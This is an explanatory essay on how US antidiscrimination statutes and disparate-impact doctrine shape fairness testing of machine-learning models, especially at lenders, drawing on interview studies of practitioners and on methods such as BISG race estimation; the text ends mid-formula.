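# How antidiscrimination law shapes fair machine learning in practice

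## The legal duties and the basic terms of machine learning

Antidiscrimination law in the United States limits how employers, landlords, lenders and similar firms may make decisions about people. Congress passed the main statutes in the 1960s and 1970s, long before machine learning was widely used, but they apply equally when a model makes the decision, according to the textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*. Fair machine learning is the branch of computer science that measures how a model's outcomes differ between groups of people and looks for ways to reduce those differences. Firms have to connect the law to this research. A bank, for example, must turn its duty not to discriminate into something its engineers can compute, and the result may not capture the whole duty. How much firms would test their models for such differences without these laws is also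 an open question.

### Whom the statutes bind

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 governs employment. It applies to employment agencies, labor unions and employers with at least fifteen employees. It forbids employers to refuse to hire people, fire them, or give them worse pay or conditions because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. These traits are called protected characteristics because the law forbids firms to base certain decisions on them. A second clause forbids employers to "limit, segregate, or classify" workers or applicants in ways that would tend to deprive them of opportunities because of such a trait. This clause proved important in a 1971 Supreme Court case.

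The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers the sale, rental, advertising and financing of homes. Its section on finance, *Discrimination in residential real estate-related transactions* in the U.S. Code, applies to loans to buy, build, improve, repair or maintain a dwelling, and to any other loan secured by a home. It also covers brokering and appraisal. The Act originally banned discrimination based on race, color, religion and national origin. Congress added sex in 1974, and handicap and familial status in 1988.

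The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 is the broadest of the three for lenders. The U.S. Code's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2020) chapter forbids a creditor to discriminate in "any aspect of a credit transaction", from a mortgage to a store card. The act at first covered only sex and marital status, but in 1976 Congress added race, color, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. The same amendments let a creditor use age in an "empirically derived credit system" if the system is statistically sound and does not count an elderly applicant's age against them. Mortgage lenders must comply with both this act and the Fair Housing Act, though a borrower cannot collect under both for the same transaction.

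Fair lending law applies to creditors. A creditor is anyone who regularly extends, renews or arranges credit, or who takes over a loan and has a part in the decision to grant it. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators in US finance, points out that companies that only sell credit scores to lenders are not covered. A lender can therefore be responsible for a score that another company built.

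### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. An employer's statement that it rejected a candidate because she is a woman would prove her case, but few employers say this, so courts have developed a procedure for circumstantial evidence. In a typical hiring case, the candidate shows that she belongs to a protected group, was qualified, and was rejected for a job that then stayed open or went to someone outside the group. The employer then offers a legitimate reason, and she must prove that the reason is a pretext. Evidence from a model can be much clearer. If a lender's scoring formula uses race as an input and lowers some applicants' scores because of it, those applicants can show disparate treatment without investigating the lender's motives.

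Disparate impact is harm that a neutral practice causes to a protected group, when the firm cannot adequately justify the practice or could replace it with a less harmful one. "Neutral" means only that the same rule applies to everyone. The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power ran a generating station in Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 it openly confined Black employees to the Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the other operating departments. When the company dropped that policy, it began requiring a high school diploma for a transfer out of Labor. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it also began requiring new employees to pass two aptitude tests to work in any department but Labor.

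Duke Power applied the same requirements to everyone, and the lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the effects still differed sharply by race. Census data showed that 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, against 12% of Black men. In a separate case before the federal employment agency, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a set of tests like Duke Power's. Neither pair of figures describes Duke Power's own applicants. The Court accepted them as proof, though they were weaker evidence than the statistics now common in such cases.

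Chief Justice Burger, writing for the Court, found that neither requirement had a demonstrable relationship to the work. The company had adopted both without any real study because, a vice president testified, it believed they would improve the workforce in general. White employees hired before the diploma rule continued to do their jobs well and win promotions. "The touchstone is business necessity," Burger wrote, and good intent does not excuse a test that acts as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and does not measure ability to do the job. He added that Title VII guarantees nobody a job and forbids discriminatory preference for any group, "minority or majority". Firms that try to correct a model by looking at race eventually have to contend with that prohibition.

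### The three steps of a disparate impact case

Disparate impact doctrine rested on court decisions for two decades, and in 1989 the Supreme Court narrowed it. *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Antonio* left the burden of persuasion with employees, so an employer only had to produce some evidence of a justification. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 reversed that part of the ruling and wrote the test into Title VII. Once employees show a disparate impact, the employer must prove its justification.

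The plaintiff must first identify a particular practice and show that it causes a disparate impact, usually by comparing the rates at which the employer selects members of different groups. Isolating the practice can be hard, so the U.S. Code lets a court treat a whole decision process as one practice if its elements are "not capable of separation for analysis". A model that combines hundreds of interacting inputs looks like a natural candidate for that exception.

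The employer must then show that the practice relates to the job it is filling and is "consistent with business necessity", or it loses the case. In lending, the more common term is business justification, which means the firm shows that the practice serves a legitimate need, such as predicting who will default.

An employer that justifies its practice can still lose. The plaintiff may propose a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the same need with a smaller disparity, and win if the employer refuses to adopt it. Congress did not define the term, but told courts to apply the law on alternatives "as it existed on June 4, 1989", the day before the Supreme Court decided *Wards Cove*. This step particularly interests computer scientists because they can often train another model and compare the two, but the statute gives almost no guidance on how good the other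 model must be.

Neither the Fair Housing Act nor the Equal Credit Opportunity Act contains a passage like this. In 2015, the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, with much the same three steps. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act that way too.

### One lender, two groups

A hypothetical lender has records of each past borrower's income, debts and payment history, and of whether the borrower repaid. Training turns such records into a model. A computer starts with a formula whose numerical weights are more or less arbitrary, then repeatedly compares the formula's predictions with what happened and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. In symbols, it searches for the weights *w* that minimize *L(w)*, the average error on past loans.

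The finished model assigns each new applicant a score, here an estimated chance of repayment between 0 and 100. To turn scores into decisions, the lender picks a threshold. This lender approves everyone who scores 80 or more. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, A and B, and we know which of them would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 800 | 600 |
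| Applicants who would default | 200 | 400 |
| Approved, would repay | 640 | 390 |
| Approved, would default | 60 | 60 |
| Selection rate | 70% | 45% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 65% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 15% |

The selection rate is the share of all applicants whom the lender approves. The true positive rate is the share of good borrowers whom it approves, which is 640 of 800 in group A. The false positive rate is the share of future defaulters whom it approves, which is 60 of 200 in the same group. "Positive" here means a prediction of repayment. Many credit models predict default instead, so a true positive is a defaulter whom the model correctly identifies. It therefore helps to check which convention a lender follows.

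A lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so it has to estimate the true and false positive rates, typically from past borrowers, who are not a random sample of applicants. The selection rate can be calculated from just the lender's decisions and the applicants' groups, which is a practical reason for the law's first step to use it.

In the example, the adverse impact ratio, which is group B's selection rate divided by group A's, is 0.64. This is below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, US agencies' rule of thumb for spotting adverse impact. A perfect model would also fall below the threshold. If the lender could foresee every default and approved exactly the people who would repay, it would select 80% of group A and 60% of group B, a ratio of 0.75. The lender will justify the disparity by the difference in repayment. A critic can answer that past injustice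 may have caused that difference, just as Burger traced the gap in test results to segregated schools. But Duke Power lost because nobody had shown that its tests predicted anything about the job, and a credit score that does predict repayment is harder to attack at the second step.

Differences in repayment don't fully explain the disparity. The lender turns away 35% of the good borrowers in group B but only 20% of those in group A. Perhaps people in group B have thin credit files, so the model can't separate good risks from bad. A less discriminatory alternative would be most likely to succeed in a case like this, because a better model might identify more of group B's good borrowers at no cost to the lender.

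A fairness constraint is a condition on a model's outcomes across groups that a firm imposes or checks when it builds the model. The lender could require an adverse impact ratio of at least 0.8, or it could require equal true positive rates. The perfect model has equal true positive rates, but its adverse impact ratio is below 0.8. Requiring equal selection rates would be stricter than requiring the 0.8 ratio. To approve 70% of group B, the lender would have to lend to 700 people when only 600 of them would repay, so any model would produce at least 100 defaults. Choosing a constraint therefore involves a view about which differences between groups a lender may act on, and the statutes do not express that view as a formula.

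Mitigation is any change a firm makes to the data, the training, the choice of model or the threshold to reduce a disparity. Before training, the lender can add rent payments for people with little credit history, give more weight to records from group B, or remove a proxy, an input that stands in for a protected characteristic because the two are strongly correlated. During training, it can minimise *L(w)* + *λD(w)* instead of *L(w)* alone, where *D(w)* measures the gap between the groups and *λ* sets how much extra error the lender will accept to shrink it.

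After training, the lender can change the threshold without changing the model. Suppose it lowers the threshold to 70 for group B only and approves 110 more people, of whom 80 would repay. The selection rate of group B rises to 56%, the adverse impact ratio reaches 0.8, and the true positive rate rises to 78%, close to that of group A. This works very well by these measures, but the lender is now applying a different rule to each group, which looks like disparate treatment if the groups are racial ones. In employment, Congress explicitly barred this in 1991 by prohibiting employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. A threshold of 70 for everyone avoids the problem but raises the ratio less. If the lender also approves 100 more people from group A, the ratio reaches only 0.7, and the lender has taken on bad loans in both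 groups.

### How a duty reaches a firm

People do this arithmetic only when they have a reason to. Legal duties are enforced against firms through complaints to an agency, private lawsuits, or supervision, which is routine inspection by a regulator whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing.

Employment law relies on victims of discrimination to start enforcement. A worker must first complain to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces Title VII. The agency investigates, then either sues the employer itself or issues a notice that allows the worker to sue. Black and colleagues describe the agency as "almost completely reactive". It can act on a larger scale against repeat discriminators, but nobody reviews a hiring test before an employer uses it, the way regulators review a drug. A rejected candidate usually doesn't know how the employer scored her or anyone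 else, and the employer does not have to explain.

People who do sue for discrimination rarely win. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* quotes the legal scholar Katie Eyer, who reports that of every 100 plaintiffs who litigate a discrimination claim to its conclusion, 4 obtain any relief. The figure leaves out settlements, so it understates what lawsuits cost employers. Disparate impact claims pose an added difficulty because the plaintiff has to propose a better practice without having seen how the firm's current one works.

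Borrowers are somewhat better placed. Under the U.S. Code, a creditor must tell applicants its decision within thirty days of a completed application, and anyone it turns down has a right to the specific reasons. An applicant may be correctly told that she has too much debt and still not learn how the lender treats other people with the same debt. If she sues and wins, she can recover her actual losses, legal costs and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. In a class action, punitive damages cannot exceed $500,000 or 1% of the creditor's net worth, whichever is less. That is a small sum for a large bank, although compensation for actual losses has no such cap. Under the Fair Housing Act, people can also complain to the housing department or sue, and the Attorney General can bring cases.

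The biggest difference between lending and employment is that regulators supervise lenders. Bank regulators and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency for consumer finance, can send examiners to a lender's offices to look for evidence of discrimination without waiting for a complaint. They can direct the lender to fix weaknesses in its program and move to formal enforcement if it does not. If they have reason to believe that a creditor has engaged in a pattern or practice of denying or discouraging applications on a forbidden ground, the statute requires them to refer the matter to the Attorney General. Examiners can also ask for information that a plaintiff lacks, including the model, the results of the lender's tests and its record of the alternatives it considered.

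The credit statute also gives lenders an incentive to test their own compliance. Since 1996, a creditor that does so and corrects any possible violation it finds has been able to withhold the results from regulators and plaintiffs, but only if the test meets the regulations' definition of a "self-test". Title VII has no comparable system of routine examination.

These statutes all remain in force. But Black and colleagues report that federal agencies largely stopped enforcing disparate impact after a presidential order in April 2025, and that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed it from the regulation that implements the credit statute.

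## Whether legal duty or ethical conviction drives fairness work

The effect of the federal retreat from disparate impact depends on why lenders test their models. Lenders that test because examiners ask for the results will probably test less, but much of the work could continue at those that test because their staff believe discrimination is wrong or because fair models are good for business.

The case that law is the driver has four premises:

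1. Firms that antidiscrimination law covers do fairness work, meaning they test their models for disparities and try to reduce them, and other firms do not.
2. The legal duty explains this difference.
3. The people who do the work name regulation as the reason for it.
4. Without the duty, the work would lapse.

The conclusion is that legal duty drives fairness work and ethical conviction does not. Ethical conviction here means a belief that it is wrong to disadvantage people because of traits like race or sex, held strongly enough that a person or firm will sacrifice something to act on it. Even if all four premises are true, they do not rule out ethical conviction as a driver. For example, a fairness team that a bank created only because of the law might do good work only because of its members' convictions.

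### The lending interviews

The best evidence for the argument comes from Black and colleagues, who conducted 35 interviews for the first empirical study of how US lenders test for discrimination in practice. The interviewees were eleven engineers, ten vendors and other third parties, seven lawyers and seven regulators, a few of whom had worked in more than one of these roles. The researchers approached more than 100 people through their professional networks and referrals. They tailored the questions to each group, asking lawyers, for example, how disparate impact doctrine informed testing at their firms, and engineers about techniques and metrics. They then coded about 38 hours of recordings and sorted the codes into themes, and a second person checked the interpretation of each transcript.

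Every interviewee at a lender subject to fair lending law described a unit dedicated to complying with it. Almost all believed that regulators expected them to test models for discrimination, and their employers had formal procedures for doing so. Typically, someone first rates a model's risk, which is higher the more directly the model affects customers. Models that approve loans or set prices get a full disparate impact analysis, and less consequential ones get a lighter review.

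Some interviewees said that legal risk motivates fairness work. A lawyer at one lender said that without "the fair lending legal risk, we wouldn't even do this review". A third-party participant said that nobody does this work out of kindness: "They do it because they're afraid of regulation." Another lawyer said that whenever news came out of a settlement elsewhere, a fair lending team used it to tell colleagues that their own lender was doing fairly well but now needed to raise its standards.

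Fair lending exams worried lenders more than lawsuits did. The lawyer who credited legal risk for the review said the bank went through these exams all the time, and that it searched for less discriminatory alternatives and documented the search mainly "to avoid an unpleasant fair lending exam". This makes sense, because exams are routine, while a lawsuit depends on a rejected applicant suspecting discrimination.

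Black and colleagues acknowledge that their sample does not represent all fair lending practitioners. They interviewed nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators, and their interviewees described a system that federal agencies have since begun to dismantle. They also recruited no matching group of firms not subject to fair lending law, so most of the comparison with such firms must come from other research.

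### Whether only covered firms do the work

Early research on technology companies suggests a stark contrast with lenders. In *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten major companies and surveyed 267 practitioners. Most interviewees worked on products like search engines, chatbots, speech recognition and image captioning, which no agency routinely examines for discrimination. Only 21% of survey respondents said their team prioritized fairness "a lot" or "a great deal", and 36% said "not at all".

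Interviewees often did fairness work on their own time, and most said their employers did not generally reward it. Their teams looked for security flaws before releasing a product, but they tended to learn about unfairness from customers or the press. One engineer said you find out "if someone raises hell online". The industry may have been even less interested in fairness than these interviews suggest, because the researchers deliberately approached teams whose products had already received bad press, and they suspected that the people who agreed to talk were unusually motivated.

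Fairness work is no longer limited to firms covered by fair lending law. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. "Responsible AI" is the technology industry's term for work on fairness, privacy, safety, transparency and similar concerns. In the early studies, many participants had never tested a model for fairness, and those who had were mostly improvising. In studies published after 2023, many practitioners describe established procedures, and some companies now employ specialists who have built their own testing pipelines. However, more than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development.

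Not all firms covered by antidiscrimination law test their models thoroughly for fairness. Deng and colleagues found a handful of studies about finance, human resources and healthcare, where antidiscrimination or privacy law applies. Organizations in these fields often formally required fairness testing but rarely provided the expertise or support to carry it out, so the testing remained ad hoc. This seems inconsistent with the formal procedures that Black and colleagues describe, but one of their interviewees, a lender's lawyer, helps explain the difference. The lender had a fair lending department but still often skipped statistical tests on models that used ordinary credit data, because it was confident that it could justify those models.

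Fairness work also means different activities in the two bodies of research. For a lender, it mostly means checking whether approvals or prices differ by race or sex. For a technology company, it could mean adding photographs of celebrities from countries whose famous people an image captioner kept misidentifying. In the survey by Holstein and colleagues, 73% of respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem had tried collecting more training data.

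The claim that legal duty drives fairness work holds only in a weaker form. Large US lenders reliably have a team and a procedure for this work, while whether other firms have them varies by company.

### Whether the duty explains the difference

Banks differ from technology companies in many ways besides their legal duties, including their experience with checking models. Lenders have relied on scoring systems for decades, and they employ people to check that a model still predicts default as well as it should. A bank that already does this can add a fairness test with relatively little extra work.

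Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) give some support to this explanation in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*. They interviewed 16 people at 13 companies, three of them in finance, about what had led their employers to take responsible AI more seriously. Many said that a company is far more likely to adopt a measure that is easy to implement. One participant from finance said that a team already paying to clean its data can check it for fairness too, and that financial firms have more time for such checks because they do not constantly try to be at the cutting edge.

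Insurance is a useful comparison with lending because insurers have a statistical tradition at least as old as lenders do. A third-party participant in the study by Black and colleagues who knew the insurance industry had not seen regular bias testing there, and thought insurers would start only if required to. This is one person's observation, but if it is right, statistical expertise alone does not lead an industry to test for discrimination.

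An engineer's account of fairness testing at lenders also suggests that pressure from regulators drives the work more than ethical conviction does. The engineer reported that testing mostly covered race and sex, though the law protects several other characteristics, and that firms were "not very interested" in extending the tests because regulators seemed satisfied. Staff had the same statistical skills and presumably the same ethical convictions for every characteristic, yet the work stopped roughly where the examiners' interest did. The gap may instead reflect a lack of data, since lenders have an accepted way to estimate race but little data on characteristics such as disability. But lenders might have looked harder for data if examiners had asked for the tests.

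Fear of bad press is a stronger competing motive. All 16 people Wang and colleagues interviewed mentioned it, and nearly all also mentioned legal compliance. Several kept examples of other companies' failures to use in meetings, and one said nothing else had worked as well. Good press hardly mattered to them. A participant from a bank said people stop trusting a bank whose brand is damaged, which suggests that lenders may be more sensitive to scandal than most firms.

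Customers matter too, and 13 of the 16 participants mentioned them, but customer demand and reputation are hard to separate from the law. One participant worked for a hiring company whose customers included small firms that could not risk bias in their systems. Those firms were presumably worried in part about discrimination claims, so the vendor may have been responding indirectly to its customers' legal duties. Another participant noted that the more press coverage an issue gets, the more likely someone is to sue over it.

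Some fairness work makes a better product. One team that Holstein and colleagues interviewed discovered that its image captioner often labeled female doctors as nurses, and traced the mistake to unbalanced training data. A company has reason to fix this even if nobody there cares about sexism. A lender that learns to recognize good borrowers whom its old model rejected will make more loans that get repaid. This business motive disappears when a fairer model performs worse, and many people told Black and colleagues that their firms would accept almost no loss of performance.

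Concern for reputation, customers and product quality can probably explain why technology companies do fairness work at all, but it explains less well why every covered lender in the study has a dedicated unit. Search and social media companies also have reputations to protect, yet their fairness programs have come and gone. The lenders have different managers, customers and histories, so a shared cause more likely explains why they all have the same kind of department, and fair lending law is the obvious candidate.

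Still, a legal duty alone is probably not enough to make firms test for fairness. Title VII has bound employers since 1965, yet fairness testing seems much less settled in human resources than in lending, where examiners routinely check. Black and colleagues therefore credit supervision in particular. Lenders test for race and sex but neglect other protected characteristics, which fits their view better than the idea that firms respond to the statute itself.

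Research on privacy can test this explanation without relying on evidence from banks. Deng and colleagues found four surveys that asked practitioners to compare the importance of responsible AI concerns. Privacy ranked first in all four, while fairness ranked high in some and low in others. In early studies, even practitioners who had never thought about fairness worried about privacy because of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and a similar Californian law. Practitioners in Europe were also more aware of responsible AI and often mentioned EU rules. We would expect these results if regulation influences what firms pay attention to. However, one of the surveys found that the public cares more about privacy than practitioners do, so companies might be responding to their users.

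### The reasons practitioners give

The lenders' staff say they do this work because of regulation, but people elsewhere give other reasons. In *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), practitioners at large technology companies discussed fairness in recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products people see. Most found fairness work somewhat stressful to combine with their daily tasks, but important and necessary. One called it "the right thing to do" because the system served millions of people, and said reading about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, had greatly shaped this view.

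*Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for people who manage data quality under the GDPR. Most of them said that audits, legal obligations and fear of fines drove their work, while fewer mentioned personal responsibility or their company's culture. One interviewee at a small company said a big fine would probably bankrupt it. The study concerns data quality rather than discrimination, and the researchers selected people with some experience of compliance, so they could be expected to mention the law.

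All of this testimony is affected by who does the work. When fairness work is voluntary and badly rewarded, the people who do it will mostly be those who believe in it, so they will often cite their convictions in interviews. Firms that are legally required to do the work hire lawyers and compliance staff, who will often cite the law. A recommender engineer and a bank's lawyer may both be telling the truth about themselves without revealing why their employers pay for the work.

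The lending interviews have two further weaknesses as evidence about motive. First, in Black and colleagues' interview guide for policy staff, the open question about what motivated a company to test for discrimination is only for companies with no legal requirement to do so. The question for people at covered firms is how disparate impact doctrine relates to their work, which invites a legal answer. Interviewers could depart from the guide, so people at banks may still have had a chance to mention ethics. Second, nearly all the remarks about motive that the researchers quote come from lawyers and third parties. Lawyers know the legal side of the work best, and a vendor of fairness testing has a commercial interest in the view that firms test only when regulators make them.

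However, the lenders' staff said that fairness work would not happen without legal pressure, and this admission deserves some weight because people usually try to make themselves and their employers look good in interviews. It would have been more flattering to say that they test because they care about their customers.

A deeper difficulty is that people who care about fairness for ethical reasons often present it as a legal risk, because that persuades their managers. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes this kind of persuasion at technology companies, based on interviews with 25 people, mostly ethics workers at large technology and consulting firms. Colleagues were friendly and said they wanted to help, but the ethics workers, whom the researchers call "ethics entrepreneurs", had little authority or budget and had to win people over one by one.

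Deng and colleagues list four ways that practitioners try to get support for fairness work: making it easier to do, linking it to long-term profit and reputation, pointing to customer demand, and pointing to current or future regulation. They found that citing regulation works especially well at companies whose managers already listen to their lawyers. In a 2021 interview study led by Bogdana Rakova, practitioners also reported promoting the work to leadership by citing its long-term benefits. These studies record which arguments succeed, which may have little to do with why people made them. For example, if an engineer who is appalled by a biased model gets it fixed by warning of a lawsuit, the company's files will show a legal motive.

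Some practitioners also argue for fairness work on ethical grounds. The lawyer who told Black and colleagues about using settlements to put pressure on coworkers also asked those coworkers, "would you really want your grandmother to know that we were doing this?" Two other interviewees described appealing to people's feelings to get their lenders to do more. They would not have needed these appeals if fear of examiners had been enough.

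People at lenders most readily give regulation as the reason for fairness work. This is weaker evidence of their own motives than it appears, but better evidence of their firms' motives, since a firm shows its motives by which arguments it responds to with money and attention.

### Whether the work would lapse

Several people told Black and colleagues that antidiscrimination work would not happen without regulatory expectations. These were predictions from people who had mostly worked where the legal duty existed. The weakening of federal enforcement since 2025 will eventually provide better evidence.

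Voluntary fairness work at technology companies seems vulnerable. Wang and colleagues interviewed people in the summer of 2023 who said that responsible AI grows when business is good and shrinks when it is bad. Some described hiring pauses that left everyone with too much to do. Several mentioned large technology firms that had cut or mistreated their responsible AI teams, but said their own companies saw this as a chance to stand out. A participant from finance doubted that any company would care much about fairness "until it starts hurting their wallets".

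Malone-Gawu's doctoral dissertation, *Beyond the Algorithm* (2025), found similar frustration in interviews with nine AI practitioners. Participants said that without a mandate, each team or company decides for itself what fairness means, and good intentions give way to deadlines. Many wanted more regulation. Nine interviews are too few to show how common this is, but the complaint matches what many larger studies have found.

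Fairness testing at technology companies has become more established in recent years, although the United States has no general law that requires it. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the work would continue without legal pressure, because a company with no current duty may be preparing for a future one. Deng and colleagues conclude from many of the studies they reviewed that companies often write policies, create jobs and set aside money because they expect regulation, such as the EU's AI Act, before anyone enforces it. A participant from finance told Wang and colleagues that the company already followed stricter rules than the law required in case the law changed. Another participant said that companies also act voluntarily to persuade regulators that stricter rules are unnecessary. Comparing firms that have a legal duty with firms that don't would miss both of these reactions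 to law.

Expected regulation can also discourage firms from doing more than current rules require. One of the same interviewees noted that the methods of a company that does so may conflict with the next set of rules.

Fairness work would probably not disappear if the legal duty ended. Some firms would continue out of habit, fear of scandal, or belief in the work, and others would keep a program in case the duty came back. But fairness teams would lose the protection that a legal requirement gives them when budgets are tight.

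### When a test is a legal risk

Without a legal duty to test, firms would have less reason to test and could even have a reason to avoid it. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal mandate could create additional legal risk for a firm.

An employer's own fairness test can become evidence against it in a disparate impact case. Suppose an employer tests its hiring model and finds an adverse impact ratio of 0.64. The record of that test contains much of what a plaintiff must prove first. A rejected candidate who sues may be able to obtain it in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side has to hand over relevant records. If the employer kept using the model, the record also shows that the employer knew about the disparity. An employer that never ran the test has no such record to hand over.

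A participant at a large entertainment company told Wang and colleagues that firms were unsure whether doing fairness work might itself create risk, since even a weak lawsuit could reach discovery and bring embarrassing things to light. Someone at a social media company said the company worked on responsible AI but was too scared to talk about that work publicly, or do anything that would make it visible, because critics might attack it as inadequate. Five of the 16 participants described cases in which regulatory pressure, "real or imagined", had held fairness work back. Discovery was one reason. Others were that some firms did not understand what the rules required, and some believed the law stopped them from collecting the data needed to measure unfairness.

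Lenders have more reason than employers to test their models for discrimination. Examiners are likely to ask lenders for test results, so having none is risky, and the privilege for self-tests protects some results from disclosure. Employers face similar liability but have no examiner to satisfy. Title VII therefore gives them a reason to use a fair model but also a reason to avoid testing whether it is fair.

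Antidiscrimination law can prompt fairness testing in one industry and suppress it in another, which is a problem for the simple argument that legal duty drives fairness work. This difference also makes the effects of partial deregulation hard to predict. If regulators stop examining lenders but private lawsuits remain possible, a lender's position starts to resemble an employer's.

None of these studies measured how many firms have decided against testing for this reason, and such firms are unlikely to volunteer the information. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined mentioned nondisclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers. Research that relies on volunteers tends to miss the most cautious companies.

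### What starts the work and what decides how far it goes

At a lender, the fair lending team advises and the business side decides whether to follow the advice. An engineer told Black and colleagues that company policy lets an executive reject a less discriminatory algorithm as not worth the cost and go ahead with the original model, but the executive then takes on the legal risk. Six other interviewees described much the same arrangement. "I don't think we have to make unprofitable decisions," said a lawyer responsible for preventing discrimination at a bank.

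Lenders rarely have a fixed rule for how much performance to give up for a smaller disparity. Before an executive gets involved, the fair lending staff have to settle the question by arguing with the colleagues responsible for the model's accuracy. One interviewee called it "the source of half of my misery in life".

In these decisions, a business treats the law as a cost, weighing the price of a fairer model against the likely price of a violation and the profit from going ahead. Weaker enforcement can therefore change what a lender does long before the lender closes its fair lending department. The team may run the same tests and make the same recommendations as before, but executives may overrule it more often because a violation is likely to cost less.

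The law also can't fully explain why lenders subject to the same statutes behave so differently. One engineer's firm searched many alternative models for a fairer one, while another lender often skipped the statistical tests. Some of the difference may come from their examiners, but much of it must come from the firms, including how skilled their staff are and how much their managers care. Even the ambitious search was partly defensive, since the engineer said it met the firm's "need to show that we could not have done any better". A former regulator who had also worked as an engineer saw a large gap between lenders that wanted to demonstrate an effort and those that wanted to find a better model.

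Technology companies make these decisions in a similar way, but with less legal pressure to follow the advice. The ethics workers interviewed by Ali and colleagues struggled most when their concerns might delay a product launch. Their companies rewarded measurable results, but the benefits of ethics work could seldom be measured, and frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships they depended on. Speaking up was personally risky, especially for people from marginalized backgrounds. The researchers also cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented.

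Without an examiner to point to, these teams use whatever leverage they can find. A participant from a manufacturer told Wang and colleagues about offering less compliance paperwork to teams that took responsible AI seriously and more to teams that did not. Someone at a social media company persuaded teams to postpone a launch for a fixed number of weeks to work on a problem. The teams accepted because they knew when the delay would end, but they only had to show effort, so a product could launch with the problem unsolved.

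Conviction therefore matters most above the minimum that regulators expect, where a lender can do more but does not have to. But a lender's legal compliance program can limit how far employees act on that conviction. One engineer at a lender wanted data scientists to consider fairness while building a model instead of leaving it to others afterwards. The lender kept its model builders away from demographic data for legal reasons, and the compliance staff took a very long time to accept that they should even talk to the engineer. The engineer left partly because of this.

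## How protected groups become data

A lender can test for discrimination against a group only if it can tell which applicants are members. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bars lenders from discriminating on nine grounds, and the Fair Housing Act adds disability and familial status for mortgages. Lenders mostly test for two of these eleven grounds, race and sex, and they usually have to guess both.

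### What a lender may ask

The main obstacle is a rule meant to prevent discrimination. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* prohibits creditors from asking about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex. A loan officer who doesn't know an applicant's religion can't hold it against her, but the lender also can't check whether its model turns down more people of her religion.

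The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 makes mortgage lenders collect and report the race, ethnicity and sex of applicants. Applicants may decline to answer, and many do, so the data have gaps. Lenders generally have no such data for car loans, credit cards and personal loans.

Small-business loans will eventually fall somewhere in between. After the financial crisis, Congress told the CFPB to collect demographic data on these borrowers, but banks fought the idea and the agency issued its rule only in 2023. It then narrowed the rule in May 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB final rule narrows small business lending data collection requirements*, the rule now covers lenders that make at least 1,000 such loans a year, up from 100, and businesses with revenue up to $1 million, down from $5 million. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*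 adds that the agency dropped the detailed race and ethnicity categories, and that collection starts on January 1, 2028.

Any lender may also ask these otherwise forbidden questions as part of a self-test. It must tell applicants that they don't have to answer, that it is asking to monitor its own compliance, and that federal law forbids it to discriminate based on their answer or refusal to answer.

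The ban also does not explain the lack of age tests, since Regulation B lets lenders ask an applicant's age. An engineer gave Black and colleagues a better explanation, that regulators seemed satisfied.

For national origin and disability, the lack of data is a more convincing reason. A lender may ask about immigration status, but the answer won't distinguish a citizen born in Vietnam from one born in Ohio. The ban on questions doesn't mention disability, yet a third-party participant told Black and colleagues that it was "much, much more difficult to collect data on". Disability is also hard to infer from a name and address.

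The CFPB's *Preventing illegal discrimination in auto lending* describes how lenders estimate an applicant's sex using a Social Security database that counts men and women by first name and birth year. If 950 of the 1,000 people with an applicant's first name and birth year are women, the lender puts the probability that the applicant is a woman at 95%.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

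To estimate race, most lenders use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers developed in the late 2000s to study disparities in care. The CFPB adopted it for auto loans and other products where lenders can't ask about race, and explained its version in a 2014 report, *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity*. Many lenders took the report as tacit permission to use BISG themselves, though the agency never made the method a fixed standard and, in the notes to its published code, *proxy methodology*, reserves the right to change it from case to case.

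BISG begins with a Census Bureau table that gives the racial breakdown of common surnames. It then looks up what share of each racial group's total population lives in the applicant's neighborhood. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, write the rule for combining the two pieces of information as follows, where the sum runs over all racial groups:

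P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) ÷ Σ [P(race | surname) × P(place | race)]

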